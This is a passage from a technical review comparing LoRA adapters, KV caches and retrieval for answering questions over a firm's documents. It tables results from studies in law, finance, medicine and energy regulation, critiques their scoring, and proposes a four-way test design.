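| Full cache | 288 MiB | 3.7 ms | 50.4 |
| Cache cut to 256 tokens | 36 MiB | 185.9 ms | 39.4 |
| Text cut to a quarter | Under 0.01 MiB | 46.1 ms | 32.9 |
| CLIK adapter | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 30.0 |
| Smaller CLIK adapter | 2.8 MiB | 3.3 ms | 26.4 |

The full cache is about as fast as the adapter and far more accurate. A cache cut down to about the adapter's size is also nine points more accurate than the adapter, but it is slower because the server must choose which 256 tokens to keep for each question. The adapter's advantage is that it uses less memory than the full cache. When 32 users asked about 32 different documents at once, the server produced 8,300 tokens a second with adapters and 5,200 with full caches.

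The firm's employees all ask about the same manual, so they could share a single cache. At Zhong and colleagues' figure of 144 KiB per token, a 65,000-token cache would take about 9 GB.

In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when an adapter starts to help. They trained one adapter for each of 40 long stories and patient records, then deleted increasing amounts of the document's cache. While much of the cache remained, the adapter added little, and on the stories it sometimes hurt. With the whole cache deleted, it added 13 to 21 points on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference answer. It provided about half that gain when 99% of the cache was deleted, leaving 110 to 160 tokens.

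The adapter usually worked best when the original model processed the document and the server turned the adapter on only for the answer. Training the adapter on questions alone also worked much better than training it with the source text in the prompt, which fits the Information Abundance Paradox from the last section. Zuo and colleagues gave every question the correct adapter, so their results don't include routing errors.

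### False answers and their sources

Most of these studies score overlap with a reference answer, which doesn't show whether a wrong answer was an invention or a refusal. The counterfactual probes come closer to showing this, and they suggest that a model answering from an adapter will be wrong more often than one with the right text in its prompt. When the retriever supplies the wrong document, the two methods do about equally badly. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, content from an unrelated document got into 5.4% of answers with CLIK and 6.3% with the text in the prompt. But a model with the text in its prompt can at least detect that the answer is missing, while one using an adapter has no text to check. Fine-tuning on new facts also tends to make models refuse less often.

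The server can trace an answer only as far as the documents whose adapters it loaded. It can link to their source pages, but it can't determine whether "five days" came from one of those adapters or from pretraining. Shared adapters weaken the link further. Jukić and colleagues train their model to write out the original passage when the adapter is loaded and the prompt contains a special marker, which could help the firm inspect what an adapter holds. A simpler check is to have a judge model compare the answer with the page that the retriever found, but processing that page loses much of the saving from keeping it out of the prompt.

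Using adapters and text together gives mixed results. Back and colleagues added three merged adapters to prompts that held either retrieved passages or the whole document:

| Test and model | Passages | Passages + adapters | Whole document | Whole document + adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 38.8 |
| NarrativeQA, Qwen3 8B | 31.2 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
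| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 76.3 |

The adapters helped every time on NarrativeQA, which scores the wording of the answer, but in only one case out of four on QuALITY, which is multiple-choice. Some of the benefit on NarrativeQA, and in Su and colleagues' original results, is therefore probably stylistic.

Adding only the top-ranked adapter was much worse, cutting Llama's accuracy with retrieved passages on QuALITY from 63.8% to 47.3%. If the firm combined adapters with retrieved passages, it would have to test that an adapter doesn't cause errors on questions the model already answers correctly from the passages alone.

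## Comparisons in law, finance, medicine and technical support

To find out whether an adapter is worth adding to its search system, the firm would have to put the same questions to the unadapted model, the model with the adapter, the model with retrieval, and the model with both. Comparing the first two measures the effect of training on the model alone, and comparing the last two measures its effect on a model that already has retrieval. These effects can be very different because the retrieved passages may already contain much of what the adapter learns.

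Few studies test all four approaches. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed research on adapting language models for clinical decisions and describe the comparative effectiveness of these approaches as unclear. Three studies do test all four. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested advice for patients recovering from surgery. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used Bangladeshi statutes and, without a retriever, gave the models the right section along with four distractors. *Studying RAG architectures and Fine-Tuned LLMs for The Energy Trading Regulations Domain*, Pellegrini's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, covered Italian energy-trading rules.

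Two more studies tested three of the four versions. Girotti (2026), in *Secure Domain Adaptation of Mistral-7B for Banking*, built an assistant for a department of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO but didn't test the unadapted model on its own. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked with the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre and didn't test an adapter-only version.

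| Study | Model | Adapter | Training data | Test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabha and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Size 16, in every block | 450 question-answer pairs by two clinical experts | 150 questions | Three clinical experts, blinded |
| Mahadi and colleagues | Six, with 0.8 to 5.1 billion weights | LoRA or QLoRA, three runs per model | 1,728 examples, each with the relevant section | 150 multiple-choice questions | Answer key, checked by two reviewers with legal training |
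| Pellegrini | Five, with 3 to 80 billion weights | QLoRA, rank 16, all linear layers | About 670 pairs by Gemini 3 Pro | 144 questions | Claude Opus 4.5, plus a keyword count |
| Girotti | Mistral 7B | Rank 8, query and value matrices | About 1,600 handwritten pairs | 100 questions | Girotti, with a colleague's checks |
| Deußer and colleagues | Three, with 2 to 7 billion weights | QLoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | 150 to 200 examples with passages | 150 questions | Automatic score |

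These are the results. For the two studies with many models, the table shows either the average or two contrasting cases.

| Study and measure | Unadapted | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabha and colleagues, % accurate | 68.0 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| Mahadi and colleagues, % right, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 71.8 |
| Mahadi and colleagues, % right, Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7 | 69.1 | 94.0 | 91.1 |
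| Pellegrini, accuracy out of 10 | 3.55 | 4.52 | 3.99 | 4.87 |
| Pellegrini, overall score out of 10 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 3.97 | 4.29 |
| Girotti, average out of 10 | – | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Deußer and colleagues, score from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | – | 0.668 | 0.725 |

Adding the adapter to retrieval usually helped. Retrieval alone outperformed the adapter alone in the Bangladeshi and Dutch studies but did worse in the other two studies that tested both.

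### Why the order changes

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many test questions could be answered from the retrieved documents. Mahadi and colleagues made sure the right section of the law was in the prompt, and retrieval beat the adapter for five of their six models. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, was too weak to use the section. It scored 28.7% with neither the section nor the adapter, 27.3% with the section alone, and 44.9% with the adapter alone.

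Pellegrini left the source documents for half of the test questions out of the search index, so retrieval was bound to fail on those questions. The adapter, however, had been trained on other questions about the same pool of documents. On the half that the index covered, retrieval raised average accuracy from 3.21 to 5.60.

In the surgical study, the training answers, reference answers and searchable documents all came from the same source material. The adapter's and retrieval's scores differed by two questions out of 150, which is effectively a tie.

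Girotti's bank assistant shows the same effect on individual questions. On three questions, the adapter alone scored at least 7 and both retrieval systems scored 0. One of these asked how to reach the machine-learning team. The adapter had memorised the contact details, which were in spreadsheets that the index didn't include. The system that combined the adapter with retrieval scored 0 even though it contained the same adapter, probably because its prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved text. An adapter can make up for a failed search, as in the DKL experiments described earlier, only if the prompt lets the model answer from memory.

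### Format and style

Training on question-answer pairs teaches a model the expected answer format, which inflates its score on a careless test of knowledge. Mahadi and colleagues' adapters learned to finish with a line giving the letter of the chosen option. When a script accepted only that exact line, one adapter for Qwen3.5 2B scored 50 percentage points above the unadapted model on 199 bar exam questions, each asked in Bangla and English. When the researchers instead compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, the gain was 3 points.

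For their main results, they used the second method and asked each question with the options in four different orders. An answer counted only if the model was right every time, so guessing would score 0.4%. This makes theirs the cleanest of the five comparisons, even though the questions are multiple-choice.

In the energy study, the adapter's clearest effect was on style, where the score rose from 4.30 to 6.07 out of 10, compared with 4.76 for retrieval. With the adapter, models also never reached the length limit, whereas the unadapted Qwen 32B reached it on 526 of its 720 answers. Scores for citing the right legal articles rose only from 3.00 to 3.23 with the adapter, but to 3.78 with retrieval.

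Pellegrini first trained on 13,000 examples, mostly about general civil law and written by GPT-5.2, and the models got worse. Accuracy improved with a set about a tenth of that size, which covered only energy law and came from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the reference answers, so the adapter learned to write like them, and some of its gain in accuracy may come from that similarity.

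For some models, a better prompt works as well as training. When Deußer and colleagues added three worked examples to Qwen2.5 7B's prompt, its score with retrieval rose from 0.668 to 0.725, the same score it reached with an adapter. The same examples made Teuken 7B and Gemma 2 2B slightly worse, while adapters improved both. It makes sense for a firm to try the examples first, since they take almost no effort to add.

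### Questions that a system should decline

Prabha and colleagues included 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which a good system should decline. The unadapted model received only the question, while the other three versions also received instructions. Nothing prompted the unadapted model to decline, so its 68% result is a poor measure of its medical knowledge. On the questions about recovery, only the version with both the adapter and retrieval did significantly better than the unadapted model.

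The combined system's figures imply that it got 116 of those 120 questions right and declined all 30 of the others. That is a strong result, with blinded experts as judges, but the 30 unrelated questions and 20 emergency scenarios had also appeared, word for word, in the validation set that the researchers used to choose the adapter and the retrieval settings. The remaining 100 questions were new. All three improved versions also gave answers that were harder to read than the unadapted model's, partly because they added standard safety text.

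In the energy study, the adapter made models worse at declining to answer. In the retrieval tests, Pellegrini told the models to return a fixed phrase if the passages lacked the answer. Without an adapter, Gemma 3 27B still answered 21% of the questions it should have declined, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 63%. With an adapter, the models tended to answer regardless. Most of the training questions had full answers, so the models got almost no practice in declining.

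The scoring hid this because the judge compared every answer with a full reference answer, so a correct refusal earned very low marks and a confident guess could earn more. Pellegrini later rescored the retrieval-only version of Gemma 3 27B with instructions that gave credit for correct refusals, and its overall score rose from 3.97 to 5.80. Under the old instructions, the two versions with an adapter had scored 4.83 and 4.86. They would need rescoring too, but they have fewer refusals to gain credit for, so the retrieval-only version could easily come out ahead.

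Even the rescoring needs some caution, because it also raised the keyword count from 1.72 to 3.33. A script computes that count without the judge, so Pellegrini must have changed more than the judge's instructions. The change in scoring moved the result by 1.83 points, while the largest gap between the four versions' average overall scores was 0.35.

Another of Pellegrini's measures, robustness, is higher when a model gives consistent answers to the same question asked five times. It was 7.97 with retrieval alone and 5.16 with both. Giving the same refusal five times counts as consistent, so this drop probably reflects the lost refusals as well.

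### Whether the adapter uses the passages better

Mahadi and colleagues tested this directly. They compared how much the supplied law helped each model before and after training:

(adapter with law − adapter without law) − (unadapted with law − unadapted without law)

Training lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score by 7.6 points without the law and by 2.9 points with it. As a result, providing the law raised the adapted model's score by 22.0 points, compared with 17.3 for the base model, but this 4.7-point difference does not show that the adapted model was better at reading the law. Across the models, the researchers found no detectable increase in how much the adapted versions relied on the right section.

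They also replaced the right section with another from the same act. For the five models that could use the law, accuracy fell by 8.0 to 15.3 points before training and by 13.8 to 14.9 afterwards, so the adapted models still used the text. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the training prompts contained only the relevant section, to save memory. The adapters were therefore not trained to find it among distractors, as they would be in RAFT-style training.

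The effect of the adapter depended on the starting model. It added 13 to 16 points to the two weakest models, with or without the law, and made no clear difference to the middle two. Gemma 4 E2B lost 11.1 points without the law and 6.0 with it. The weak models probably learned how to handle exam questions, which the strong ones could already do, so the strong ones got only the drawbacks of training.

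That pattern changed on real bar exam questions in Bangla, with passages from an ordinary dense retriever. The adapter raised Qwen3.5 4B's score from 28.6% to 36.5%, although it had hurt the model on the other test, and lowered Gemma 4 E2B's from 37.7% to 32.8%. A firm therefore can't assume that an adapter's effect on one set of questions will hold on another.

### Weak retrieval and weak scores

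Researchers often spend more effort on the adapter than on the search system it competes with. Girotti wrote 1,600 training pairs by hand, but the retriever supplied only three fragments of about 500 characters each, roughly 250 words in total. Girotti then tried more advanced methods on the 21 questions where both retrieval systems had scored 3 or less. One split each question into smaller searches, and another checked the answer against the passages and tried again if it lacked support. Both more than doubled the average score. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the answers involved randomness and Girotti had picked the questions for their low scores. Still, the gain suggests that better retrieval could have put both retrieval systems well ahead of the adapter.

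*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for four models already specialised for medicine. They averaged 67% both without retrieval and with ordinary online retrieval, but 75% when the system searched and reasoned in several steps. These models were not LoRA adapters, but the comparison shows that a specialised model can still benefit from retrieved documents if the search is good enough.

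Deußer and colleagues tuned their retriever. A language model pretrained on legal text ranked the right passage in the top ten for 25.6% of questions, which rose to 77.4% after two rounds of training and the addition of word matching. Word matching alone reached 67.8%, which shows why it is useful to compare a trained retriever with a simple one.

Their weak point was the scoring. The score, RePASs, is (E − C + O + 1)/3. E is how well the passages support each sentence of the answer, C is how far they contradict it, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. These are the figures for Qwen2.5 7B:

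| Version | Support | Contradiction | Obligations covered | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Retrieval | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Retrieval, with examples in the prompt | 0.971 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.725 |
| Retrieval and adapter | 0.926 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.725 |

A model that had never seen the rulebooks scored almost as well as one given the relevant pages, although Deußer and colleagues found that its answers misstated obligations and cited nothing. Vague statements can score well because they contradict very little and some sentence in the passages will usually support them. The adapter's higher total score therefore doesn't establish that its answers are more accurate. The rise in obligations covered is better evidence that the adapter made fuller use of the passages, but that measure also favours long answers.

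The gain didn't carry over to other legal text. On questions about Australian case law, the same adapters lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.642 to 0.581 and Gemma 2 2B's from 0.477 to 0.453; only Teuken 7B improved. The adapted models kept giving the short answers that suit questions about a rulebook. If the firm trains an adapter on its policy manual, it should test that adapter separately on contracts before using it for them.

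### Studies that leave out the comparison

Other studies don't isolate the adapter's contribution. In *HPC-LLM*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) trained a rank-64 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, using 9,000 to 24,000 mostly synthetic question-answer pairs about supercomputers. On 1,000 prompts, with retrieval switched on for every model, the adapted model did nearly as well as Qwen2.5 14B. They didn't test Llama 3.1 8B without the adapter, so the unadapted model might have done as well.

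The scoring is also too lenient to be conclusive. One component measures how similar the answer is to the question, so repeating the question raises the score. Another gives full marks once an answer contains 5% of a list of about 50 technical terms, which is only three terms. Neither would detect a command that deletes a user's files.

Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, trained a rank-64 adapter for Llama 2 7B on a software company's documentation. GPT-4 marked 44% of the adapted model's answers correct, 38% correct with extra details and 18% wrong. The answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. The results are useful for describing how an adapted model pads its answers, but the study has no comparison with the unadapted model or with retrieval, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

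Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 26,104 hospital discharge summaries. They report a score of 0.58 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. We can't tell from this score whether the adapter reduced hallucination, because a summary with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with a correct one. Their separate fact-checking program is more relevant because it compares each claim with the patient's record. It had 89% precision and 82% recall on 3,786 claims.

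Unlike most of the other comparisons, *Hallucinations and Truth* (Baqar and Khanda, 2025) reports that DoRA, a LoRA variant, beat both LoRA and retrieval, with 90.1% accuracy on 20,000 FAQ-style queries. FAQ questions tend to be repetitive and have standard answers, which may favour an adapter. A test on questions that employees phrase themselves would be needed to show whether the lead holds.

### A four-way test for the firm

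The firm can avoid most of these problems with little effort. Apart from the passages, all four versions should get the same instructions, including what to do when they can't answer. As in the closed-book test, someone who hasn't seen the training pairs should write the questions, and some of the questions should have no answer in the manual. The firm should report results on those questions separately, because an overall average could hide a model's tendency to answer everything.

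The test also has to be large enough. With 150 questions and 90% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between versions could easily be chance. Reliably telling 91% from 95% would take about 600 questions per version if each version had different questions. Using the same questions for all four versions reduces that number, because the firm can compare any two versions using only the questions on which they disagree.
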